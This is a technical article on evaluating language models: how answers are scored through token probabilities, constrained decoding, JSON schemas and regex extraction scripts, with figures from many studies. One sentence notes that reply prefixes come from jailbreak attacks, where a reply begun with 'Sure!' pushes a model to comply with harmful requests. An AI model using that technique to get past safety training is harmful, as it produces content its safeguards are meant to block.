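The most common fix is to write the start of the model's reply so that a letter naturally comes next. Cappelletti and colleagues used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". With this opening, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable next token was a valid letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions, up from 9.5% without it. Average accuracy across 14 benchmarks rose for all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Asking the model in the prompt to answer only with an option had less consistent effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

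The prefix did not work everywhere. With it, Phi-4's share of valid letters on MMLU rose from 10.7% to only 41.2%. A prefix also makes it hard for the model to refuse or to object that no option is right. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which someone starts the model's reply with "Sure!" to make it comply with a harmful request. The model also still has to answer without written reasoning.

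Many models have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, and published studies differ in which one they use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 models. All 15 scored higher on MMLU with the space included in the token, mostly by less than three points, and the change moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense story endings, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

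Adding a space can also break the method. Guo and colleagues put one before each of the five ratings in a prompt for grading summaries. On Qwen3-4B, the option mass rose from almost zero to 0.99, but all five ratings began with the same space token, so the first token could not distinguish a 1 from a 5. Evaluators should check that the options still have different first tokens after the exact prompt they plan to use.

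### Scoring the words of each option

The evaluator can drop the letters and compare the probabilities of the answers themselves. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each option, or adds their logarithms, and picks the option with the highest result. This is useful when a base model has trouble connecting letters with answers, but the wording of the options then affects the result.

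One problem is that multiplying token probabilities favors short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Suppose "Paris" is one token with probability 0.20, and "the city of Lyon" is four tokens with probability 0.60 each. The product for the longer answer is 0.13, so the program picks Paris. If it averages the token probabilities instead, it picks Lyon with 0.60, partly because "city of" is easy to predict. Neither rule is right in general. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* divides the total log-probability by the number of characters on four benchmarks whose options vary in length, and uses the undivided total on the others.

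Synonyms can also take probability away from the correct option. If the correct option is "computer", a model may put much of its probability on "PC", which isn't on the list. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) compensate by adjusting each option's score for how likely the option is in that kind of task without the question. This improved the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. However, synonyms cannot always change the label. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 and all other strings share 0.15, the second option would reach only 0.40 even if every other string were a synonym for it. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives the general condition that the label cannot change if the total probability of other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

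For short answers, a program can add up the probabilities of the spelling variants. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) does this for "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front. The total accounts for differences in capitals and spaces, but it leaves out replies that start "The marble was".

Removing the list of options changes what the test measures. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, rewrote each option as a full statement and checked which statement each of 95 models gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose slowly with model size, but it rose steeply on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included the question and all the options, scoring the options by probability gave results that followed the ordinary ones.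 The probability of a free-standing sentence is therefore a poor substitute for a large model's answer to a question.

### When probabilities are still the right tool

Letter probabilities are a sound default for a base model with solved examples in the prompt. They take so little compute that they can be measured repeatedly during training, and the Hugging Face comparison suggests that generating the letter would give almost the same score.

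Letter probabilities are also useful when the evaluator wants a distribution over the options, as in some surveys of models' opinions. One run gives the probability of every option, which would otherwise take many sampled responses to estimate. This only works if the option mass is high, and the result describes what the model tends to write, which can differ greatly from the odds implied by the question. Lovering and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had drawn a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red ones. It gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was about 50%.

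The probability of a letter at the end of a reasoning model's response depends on the reasoning before it, and different reasoning might have led to a different letter. To learn how much the answers vary, the evaluator has to sample several complete responses and count the labels.

### Interfaces that hide the probabilities

Anyone with a model's weights can read every probability, but companies that offer models over the internet decide what to reveal. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could get probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o but none from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison because the interfaces they used did not provide the necessary values. To get comparable scores for open and closed models, researchers will usually have to read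 written answers from all of them.

A list of 20 tokens may also omit some of the options. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models simulate survey answers from different countries, gives each missing option a capped share of the leftover probability and then rescales. If the list contains no usable option, the study assigns every option the same probability. That rule is risky because it would record a model about to refuse as a respondent evenly divided between the options, when a missing value would be more accurate.

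## Forcing the output into a fixed format

Evaluators who cannot see a model's probabilities have to work from its written answer, which is easier to read if it always appears in the same place. Many use JSON, such as {"reasoning": "The base is 6, so ...", "answer": "C"}. A program reads the "answer" field and ignores the rest. A schema formally specifies the fields and the values each may hold.

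A format instruction describes the structure in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Constrained decoding enforces the structure by masking, which means setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared the two methods on six open models. The format was valid in 55.7% of responses with an instruction alone and in 92.2% with masking. The remaining masked responses probably reached the output limit before the structure was complete. Masking adds little time on current software, and Verma found that it slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

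A fixed format can also change which answer the model gives. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and whether the instruction or the masking causes it.

### What masking does to the probabilities

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masked probability of the next token as

p_mask(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁) · 1[sₜ is allowed] / Zₜ

Here p is the model's probability, and Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. Dividing by Zₜ makes the allowed tokens' probabilities add to 1.

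The result usually differs from the model's own distribution restricted to valid responses, which is

p_valid(x) = p(x) · 1[x is valid] / P(valid)

In this formula, x is a complete response and P(valid) is the total probability of all valid responses. An evaluator would get this distribution by letting the model write freely many times and throwing away every response that broke the format.

Suppose the format allows only the letter A or B followed by a closing quotation mark. The model's first letter is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The quotation mark follows B with probability 0.9 but follows A with probability 0.1, because "A" is usually the first word of a sentence such as "A closer look favours B".

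| First letter | Probability of the letter | Probability of a valid continuation | Probability of both | Share with masking | Share among valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 60% | 14% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 40% | 86% |

Masking doesn't change the probabilities of the two letters, since both are allowed, and then it forces the quotation mark. It therefore returns A 60% of the time, regardless of how unlikely the model was to stop after A. Without masking, valid responses have a total probability of 0.42, and A accounts for only 0.06 of that, or 14%.

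Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from the restricted distribution is impractical for most formats, and researchers have developed several approximations. With a short list of labels, though, a program can compute and compare the probabilities of the complete labels. It can also discard invalid responses and try again, which would take 2.4 attempts on average in this example.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the format permits the correct answer. Masking then divides the probability of the correct answer by a product of numbers that are at most 1, so that probability cannot fall. They tested this by having a second model turn the free reasoning of six Qwen models into final answers, with and without masking. Masking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

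The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which matters to an evaluator. If B is correct in the example, masking raises the share of right labels from 36% to 40%, consistent with the theorem, but it also raises the share of wrong labels from 6% to 60%. Without masking, 58% of the responses would have been extraction failures, which a person could have read. A similar problem arises when the list of permitted values has no entry for a refusal, because the software then records every refusal as one of the options.

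### Reasoning before or after the answer

A model writes the fields of a JSON response from first to last. If "answer" comes before "reasoning", the model gives its answer without first writing any steps, just as with a one-word answer. The reasoning that follows cannot change the label. A validity check will not catch the problem, because the order of fields does not matter in JSON.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return JSON, it put the answer before the reason in every response. Its low score therefore reflects how well it did the task when it answered immediately.

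Leaving out the reasoning field can also lower accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 hard mathematics problems and requested JSON with only an answer field. It solved 17% of them, compared with 59% when the JSON also had a field for reasoning. Three other models lost at most about five percentage points without the reasoning field. Fan did not enforce the format, so those models may have written their steps outside the JSON.

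Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, enforced an answer-only schema on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Valid responses rose from 61.5% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Accuracy fell most on two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam and colleagues started the debate by testing models that are now old. On GSM8K, they compared free-text answers with answers to prompts that asked for JSON, either with or without specifying the fields.

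| Model | Free text (%) | JSON, no schema (%) | JSON with schema (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.33 | 89.66 | 89.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.51 | 86.99 | 23.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.99 | 74.70 | 49.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.13 | 64.67 | 48.90 |

"Let Me Speak Freely?" concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that parsing errors were not the main reason. Llama-3-8B's results on the last-letter task support this, with a performance gap of 38 points and parsing errors in only 0.15% of responses. But about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses on GSM8K failed to parse, so extraction failures probably explain much of its drop to 23% accuracy.

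On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, most clearly when Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors.

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its criticisms were specific and anyone could check them against the published data. *Say What You Mean* showed that the prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

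The free-text scores also depended on the extraction method. Tam and colleagues had used a language model to extract the answers and called it a perfect parser. On one set of recorded Llama-3-8B responses, accuracy was 35% with a strict regular expression, 57% with the language model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

Kurt then wrote new prompts and ran Llama-3-8B again. Structured output scored higher than unstructured output on GSM8K (78% to 77%), the last-letter task (77% to 73%) and a task about shuffled objects (44% to 41%). These results are good evidence that poor prompts had caused the large losses for this model, but weak evidence for Kurt's broader claim that structured output improves performance. The largest gain, four points on the last-letter task, is a difference of only six answers out of 150.

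In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) repeated the comparison and confirmed the result for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini also did about equally well with and without structure on two of the tasks. But on shuffled objects, it scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Better prompts had removed much of the loss that Tam and colleagues reported, but not all of it.

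### Separating the instruction from the masking

Lee and colleagues designed their study to measure the two possible causes separately. Ten models answered competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The prompt described the format, gave examples of it, or both. They ran each prompt with and without masking, and counted a correct answer even if its format was invalid. The table gives each model's average score over the three tests, without hidden reasoning.

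| Model | Free text (%) | Change with instruction only (points) | Change with instruction and masking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
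| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open and the last four are closed. For the open models, Lee and colleagues attribute 3.9 points of the average loss to the instruction and 1.6 to masking. They also compared the answers question by question for each combination of open model, test and format. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the instruction alone.

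A likely reason is that the format changes how much the model writes. In 71% of the comparisons, the structured response was shorter than the free one. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, whether it grew or shrank. A request for JSON may therefore work partly like a request for a short answer, even when the schema has a reasoning field.

Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average from the instruction. The exception was GPT-5-nano, an older model. GPT-5.4-nano did well in JSON even with masking, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when masking enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output mainly covered JSON.

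The first scoring script exaggerated the losses because it missed many correct mathematical answers, which are written differently in each format. The average loss on mathematics was 10.1 points with the script but 6.6 when a language model compared each response with the answer key, so about a third of the apparent harm to reasoning came from extraction errors.

### A study that blames the masking

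Verma reached the opposite conclusion in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". He ran three models on 200 GSM8K problems, five times each.

| Model | Free text (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Requesting JSON raised two of the scores and lowered the third by 3.4 points. Masking lowered all three, but only Llama's fell sharply, by 25.3 points, so the evidence against masking comes mostly from one model. In an earlier run, however, requesting JSON had appeared to cause a 27-point loss. Verma traced this to hidden reasoning, which he had left on in the free-text condition. The responses hit the output limit, and Qwen3-8B's free-text score was 27.2%.

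Verma does not give the schema, output limit or scoring rule for the final experiment, so the cause of Llama's loss of accuracy is hard to identify. The schema must have left some room for written steps, because an 8-billion-parameter model could hardly solve 93.9% of these problems without any. Llama may have put its answer before its reasoning. It may also have written its steps before the JSON when its output was unconstrained, and been unable to do so when masking blocked all text outside the structure. Reading a few dozen of its responses would probably show the cause.

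In another of Verma's experiments, models had to call software functions in a set format. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time without masking, and adding it did not change their accuracy. Qwen3-8B produced valid calls 84.5% of the time. Masking raised this to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5% because many of the valid calls were still wrong.

Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn meeting requests into calendar entries. With an instruction alone, all 200 entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With masking, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. If masking had blocked only invalid entries, it would have had almost nothing to block. The software probably enforced something narrower than the validity check, such as a particular spacing or order of fields, or else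 the prompts differed. An evaluator whose model already follows the format has little to gain from masking and should compare answers with and without it before adopting it.

### Long schemas and short output limits

Fan argues that the loss from a fixed format depends on how much spare capacity a model has for the task. The main experiment used 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH and a 1,774-character instruction that required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36 points lower in this format than in free text, but a higher output limit removed most of the loss.

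| Format | Limit in tokens | Accuracy (%) | Responses that hit the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 88.7 | 0 |
| JSON | 2,048 | 52.5 | 49 |
| JSON | 4,096 | 81.7 | 9 |
| JSON | 8,192 | 84.0 | 2 |

Fan reports that extraction never failed on these tests. But the script took the last number in the text when it could not find the final-answer field, so a response that stopped halfway through a solution could still receive a label. Of the 49 incomplete responses, 45 counted as wrong.

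GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's argument. Its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% although none of its responses hit the limit, and raising the limit did not help. When Fan asked for the same elements in ordinary prose, the model scored 53.7%, so the longer instructions explain about 9 of the 28 lost points and the JSON structure about 19. In a separate run, its score also fell as the schema grew, from 58.3% with a single reasoning field to 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full schema.

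The evidence that stronger models are unaffected is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with and without the long schema in the main experiment. In a later check it scored 60% and 63% with that schema, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's service. If that is right, results from closed models can shift by nearly 30 points without warning. Otherwise, the schema affected Sonnet all along. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but this is a difference of seven answers and is not statistically significant.

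Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. That fits Fan's results on GSM8K, where JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. When most tasks are easy, the average effect of format can be small even if scores fall sharply on a few hard ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies from 2026 that disagree most used very different tests.

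| | Lee and colleagues | Verma | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 500 from MATH | 200 from GSM8K | 100 from the hardest level of MATH |
| Structure | Reasoning, then answer | JSON, fields not stated | Long schema with many fields |
| Masking | With and without | With and without | None in the main experiment |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | Not stated | 2,048 tokens |
| Mathematics scoring | Language model compares answers | Not stated | Answer field, otherwise last number |

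Two of these studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON raised its mathematics score by 1.1 points, whereas Fan found that it lowered the score by 36. With the same output limit of 8,192 tokens, Fan's loss shrinks to 4.7 points. In Fan's test, too, Haiku did slightly better in JSON than in free text when given a single reasoning field. The output limit and the long schema explain nearly all of the difference between the two results.

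Both studies that tested masking included Qwen3-8B, and masking lowered its scores only slightly on average, by about two points in one study and one point in the other. The instruction had opposite effects, lowering the model's average by 6.6 points in *The Format Tax* and raising its GSM8K score by 4.2 points in Verma's test. GSM8K is easier, and part of the gain may come from extraction, since a number in a named field is easier to find than one in free text.

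Lee and colleagues did not test Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the large loss from masking. Some effects were also larger than their average of 1.6 points. For mathematics in JSON, the setting closest to Verma's, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points with the instruction alone and 11.0 with both the instruction and masking. SmolLM3-3B's loss rose from 11.9 to 22.8 points when masking was added. The instruction still caused more of the average loss, but masking can seriously worsen particular models' results.

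The scoring rule can affect whether masking appears to help. Lee and colleagues, who accepted correct answers in broken formats, found a small loss from masking, while Nguyen and colleagues, who counted such answers as wrong, found a gain. For Ray's three small models, masking lowered scores by 8.7 points when every correct answer counted, but by only 1.0 when the JSON also had to be valid.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

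The studies' findings are more consistent about the remedy. Lee and colleagues let the models answer in free text, then asked them in a second pass to put the answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy compared with doing both at once in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, test and format, and worsened it in two. Switching on hidden reasoning before a single formatted response improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

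Fan got a similar result with a single prompt that told the model to reason first and write the JSON afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. Software can also leave the reasoning unconstrained and start masking only when the model produces a set trigger before its final answer.

A second pass sometimes does more than copy the answer. Qwen3-8B scored about seven points higher on the science questions after the second pass than in free text. It may have solved some questions again, or picked a letter where the first response had not chosen one. Either change is useful in a product, but in an evaluation the label should match the first answer.

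Two passes also use roughly twice as many tokens as one, so when classification needs no written steps, a single answer field with a fixed list of values is more efficient.

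## Scripts that search the text for the answer

A second pass uses more tokens, so many evaluators let the model answer in ordinary text, ask it to end with a set phrase, and run a script that searches for that phrase. A script takes almost no compute, and anyone can read its rules, but it repeats the same mistake on every response written in the same way. Models differ in how they write, so these mistakes can favour one model over another and do not average out over a long test.

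### The three patterns of MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, lettered A to J. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, quote the regular expressions in its evaluation code, which tries them in this order (the misread texts are invented):

| Step | Pattern | Intended match | Text that it misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` | "the answer is (C)" | "the answer is Helium" gives H |
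| 2 | `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])` | "Answer: C" | "Answer: Both forces" gives B |
| 3 | `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)` | The last letter that stands alone | "It must be C, as I said" gives I |

In this notation, `[A-J]` means any one capital letter from A to J, a question mark after a character makes it optional, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. The first two patterns do not require the letter to stand alone, so they accept the first letter of a longer word. The third does, but "A" and "I" are also English words, so a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help" would get the label I.

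The script tries the next pattern only if the previous one finds nothing, so if the first pattern makes a false match, the script keeps it. For "The answer is Helium, option C", the script returns H, although the third pattern would have found C.

A script also needs a rule for responses with several matches. Taking the last match suits reasoning models, which often correct themselves, but it failed on the invented response given earlier, which ended by discussing a wrong option.

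If no pattern matches, the MMLU-Pro code picks an option at random, according to Nowak and colleagues. With ten options, the random pick is right one time in ten. Compared with marking unmatched responses wrong, this adds a tenth of the failure rate to the score, or half a percentage point if 5% of responses have no match. The code can therefore mark a refusal correct, and it marks a correct answer in an unusual format wrong nine times out of ten. The random pick should seldom matter, because the third pattern finds a letter in most responses that discuss the options. That pattern is the greater risk because its guesses look like ordinary labels.

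The script then normalises the match. For numbers, this can mean removing currency signs, thousands separators, units and LaTeX commands such as `\boxed{}`, which draws a box around a final answer. Each step can introduce errors. Deleting commas turns 1,200 into 1200, but it also turns the pair 3,4 into 34, and deleting units makes 5 cm equal to 5 m. A text comparison also fails to match 1/2 with 0.5, so some evaluators use a program that tests mathematical equivalence. Verma prefers such programs in principle but advises testing them on hand-labelled responses that include units, intermediate numbers and several boxes.

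### Lost answers and false ones

Most parsing errors have one of seven causes. The examples are again invented, and the error depends on the script.

| Cause | End of the response | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Option's text instead of its letter | "It is the fornix." | No label |
| Markup | "The answer is **C**" | No label from a pattern that expects a bare letter |
| Article read as an option | "C. A closer look confirms this." | A |
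| Intermediate number | "6 × 3 = 18, so seven are left." | 18 |
| Self-correction | "The answer is B. No, it is C." | B |
| Several answers | "Both B and D fit." | D |
| Truncated output | "Option B would imply that" | B |

The first two usually cause extraction failures, which can only lower the score if the evaluator counts blanks as wrong. The others mostly cause false extractions, which can move it either way. The total effect is

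measured accuracy − true accuracy = g − l − f · q

Here g is the share of all responses that are wrong but receive the correct label, l is the share that are right but receive a wrong label, f is the share without a label, and q is the accuracy among the unlabelled responses. Because g and l can cancel out, a score can be almost exact even when many labels are wrong.

Extraction can fail for several reasons on a single response. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a response in which Qwen3-32B boxed the text of an option instead of its letter and added further LaTeX commands. One extraction rule found nothing, another took an answer from the reasoning passage, and a third returned "C", the unit of measurement in the option's text. A rule that searched for a letter in brackets found the right answer. They also warn about questions that ask which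 statement is *not* correct. While reasoning, the model may write "B is correct" about a true statement, and a script that searches for such phrases will record B as the answer.

Truncated reasoning can produce either kind of error. In the study by Jo and colleagues, which limited responses to 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses stopped before the reasoning ended. They scored each model's unfinished responses with the rule that had worked best for that model overall. For Qwen3-8B, this rule took the last standalone capital letter as the answer. It labelled all but 4.4% of the unfinished responses and matched the answer key on 42.1%. These matches added about 2.6 points to the model's score, although the model had not reached a final answer in any of those responses. For R1-Qwen3-8B, a small DeepSeek model, the best rule searched for phrases and left 55.3% of the unfinished responses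 without a label.

### Three rules for one set of answers

To isolate the effect of the script, Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K problems once, then scored the saved text with three rules. The "####" in the second rule is GSM8K's marker for final answers.

| Rule | Right answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37 |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87 |
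| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59 |

Adding patterns to catch more formats can make a script much worse. The third rule has the same fallback as the first, but it found 472 fewer correct answers. Its extra patterns matched intermediate arithmetic, so the script often stopped before it reached the fallback.

The strict second rule missed some answers because the final value did not follow the marker. But taking the last number is not a good rule in general, since it would return 3 instead of 18 for "She has 18 left after 3 days". Verma did not compare the labels with human readings, so his experiment shows how much the rules differ but not which score is closest to the truth. A short name such as "strict" is also not enough to reproduce a rule. In Verma's experiment with output limits, the same model scored 92.04% at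 the same limit of 512 tokens under a rule that he also calls strict.

### Five rules and five reasoning models

Jo and colleagues asked whether the choice of rule also changes which model looks best. They tested three Qwen3 models and two small DeepSeek models with five rules:

- **Strict match** takes the text after phrases such as "The answer is".
- **Flexible extract** looks for an option letter in brackets near the end.
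- **Instructed format** asks the model to write `"answer": "C"` and searches for that.
- **Answer is correct** accepts more phrasings, such as "C should be the answer".
- **Last extract** takes the last capital letter that stands alone.

The instructed format changes the prompt, so its scores come from different responses. The other four rules allow a comparison on the same text.

On MMLU, the Qwen3 models ranked 8B, 32B, 14B with strict match; 8B, 14B, 32B with flexible extract; and 14B, 32B, 8B with "answer is correct". The three models' best scores were within 1.7 points of each other, so a small difference in extraction errors was enough to reorder them.

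The differences were much larger on GSM8K, for which the researchers used versions of the rules that search for numbers.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | R1-Llama-8B (%) | R1-Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible extract | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Answer is correct | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
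| Instructed format (different prompt) | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |

R1-Llama-8B scored 36 points higher than Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, under the "flexible extract" rule, but 26.5 points lower under the "answer is correct" rule. Flexible extract comes from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation package, so a researcher who kept the package's settings could have published the 36-point lead.

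The patterns that Jo and colleagues print reveal causes of some of the low scores. The strict pattern for multiple choice requires a capital T in "The answer is", so it misses "So the answer is C." This may help explain why no model scored above 15.7% on MMLU-Pro with that pattern. The last-letter pattern requires another character after the letter, so it misses a response that ends in "C" with no full stop.

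The flexible pattern accepts only the letters A to D, which covers every option in MMLU but not all ten in MMLU-Pro. With this pattern, the three Qwen3 models scored 47.2%, 47.1% and 47.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 68.4%, 65.2% and 64.2% with "answer is correct". The nearly identical scores suggest a ceiling, which the researchers probably created by reusing the pattern without adding the extra letters.

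The extraction rule can change the size of a model's lead even when it doesn't change the ranking. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen3-8B was 3.1 points ahead of R1-Llama-8B under the last-letter rule and 15.9 points ahead under the "answer is correct" rule.

### Failure rates by model and benchmark

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured extraction failures for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and their script captured the rest of that line. The table shows, for some of these models, the percentage of responses in which the script found no such line. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

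| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 26.0 | 36.4 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 3B | 21.8 | 47.4 | 32.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 16.1 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

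Larger models generally followed the format more often, but there were exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3 3B failed to follow it almost twice as often as the 1B model. Llama-3 70B had the lowest failure rates in its family on the three multiple-choice tests but the highest on MATH. It may have been trained to end mathematical solutions with a different phrase and kept using that phrase despite the prompt, though the failure rates alone cannot confirm this.

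Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the script's scores with labels from a large language model to find out how many correct answers the script had missed. The labelling model had agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 checked responses. On MMLU-Pro, extraction failures lowered Llama-3 3B's score by 14.0 points and the 70B model's by 2.9, which exaggerated the larger model's lead by 11 points. On MATH, they lowered the 3B model's score by 4.5 points and the 70B model's by 71.5, which favoured the smaller model.

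The comparison would still be unfair if the script failed equally often on both models, because each model's score falls by f · q, where f is the share of its answers left unlabelled and q is the share of those that were correct. The MMLU-Pro figures imply that q was about 30% for the 3B model and 48% for the 70B model. At those rates, if the script had failed to label 10% of each model's answers, the 3B model would have lost 3.0 points and the 70B model 4.8.

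Scores can also be badly wrong even when extraction rarely fails. Qwen-3 32B lost 1.3 points to extraction failures on MMLU-Pro but another 36.4 because the captured text did not match the answer key. As a result, it fell 19 places among the 36 models. The script required an exact match with the letter, so a line like "Final answer: B) Paris" would have counted as wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute similar losses on reading tests to answers that followed the format but were too wordy. Removing everything after the letter would probably have recovered many answers on the multiple-choice tests.

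Models whose answers the script parsed well rose in the ranking because other models lost so many points. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places, although the script changed its average multiple-choice score by only 0.3 points. In a few cases the script gave too much credit. It raised the GPQA score of Apertus 8B by 5.8 points, and the whole increase came from responses in which the script had found an answer line. Some of that difference may come from errors in the reference labels.

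### A script with almost no failures

Some extraction scripts rarely fail. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, collected 84,416 GSM8K responses from each of three models, and their script failed on fewer than 0.1%. It looks for a number after "####", then in a box, then after "the answer is", and if it finds none, it takes the last number in the text. This last step kept failures rare because a solution to a school mathematics problem almost always contains a number.

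All three models were prompted to use the "####" marker, but how often they did so varied widely. The table shows which pattern supplied the label. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, shows what each model would have scored if the script had contained only the first pattern.

| Model | "####" (%) | Box (%) | "The answer is" (%) | Last number (%) | Accuracy, all patterns (%) | Accuracy, "####" only (%) |
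|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 99.9 | <0.1 | – | <0.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9 | 14.7 | – | 0.4 | 90.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | <0.1 | 22.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 1.2 |

A researcher who wrote the script while reading Tülu's responses would have had no reason to add a second pattern, because the first would have caught 99.9% of them. That script would have put Qwen nine points behind Tülu, whereas the full list of patterns puts it 4.5 points ahead. It would also have made Llama appear unable to do school mathematics. A rule tuned on one model penalises the next because it is fitted to the first model's writing habits, and checking it on the first model will not reveal the problem.

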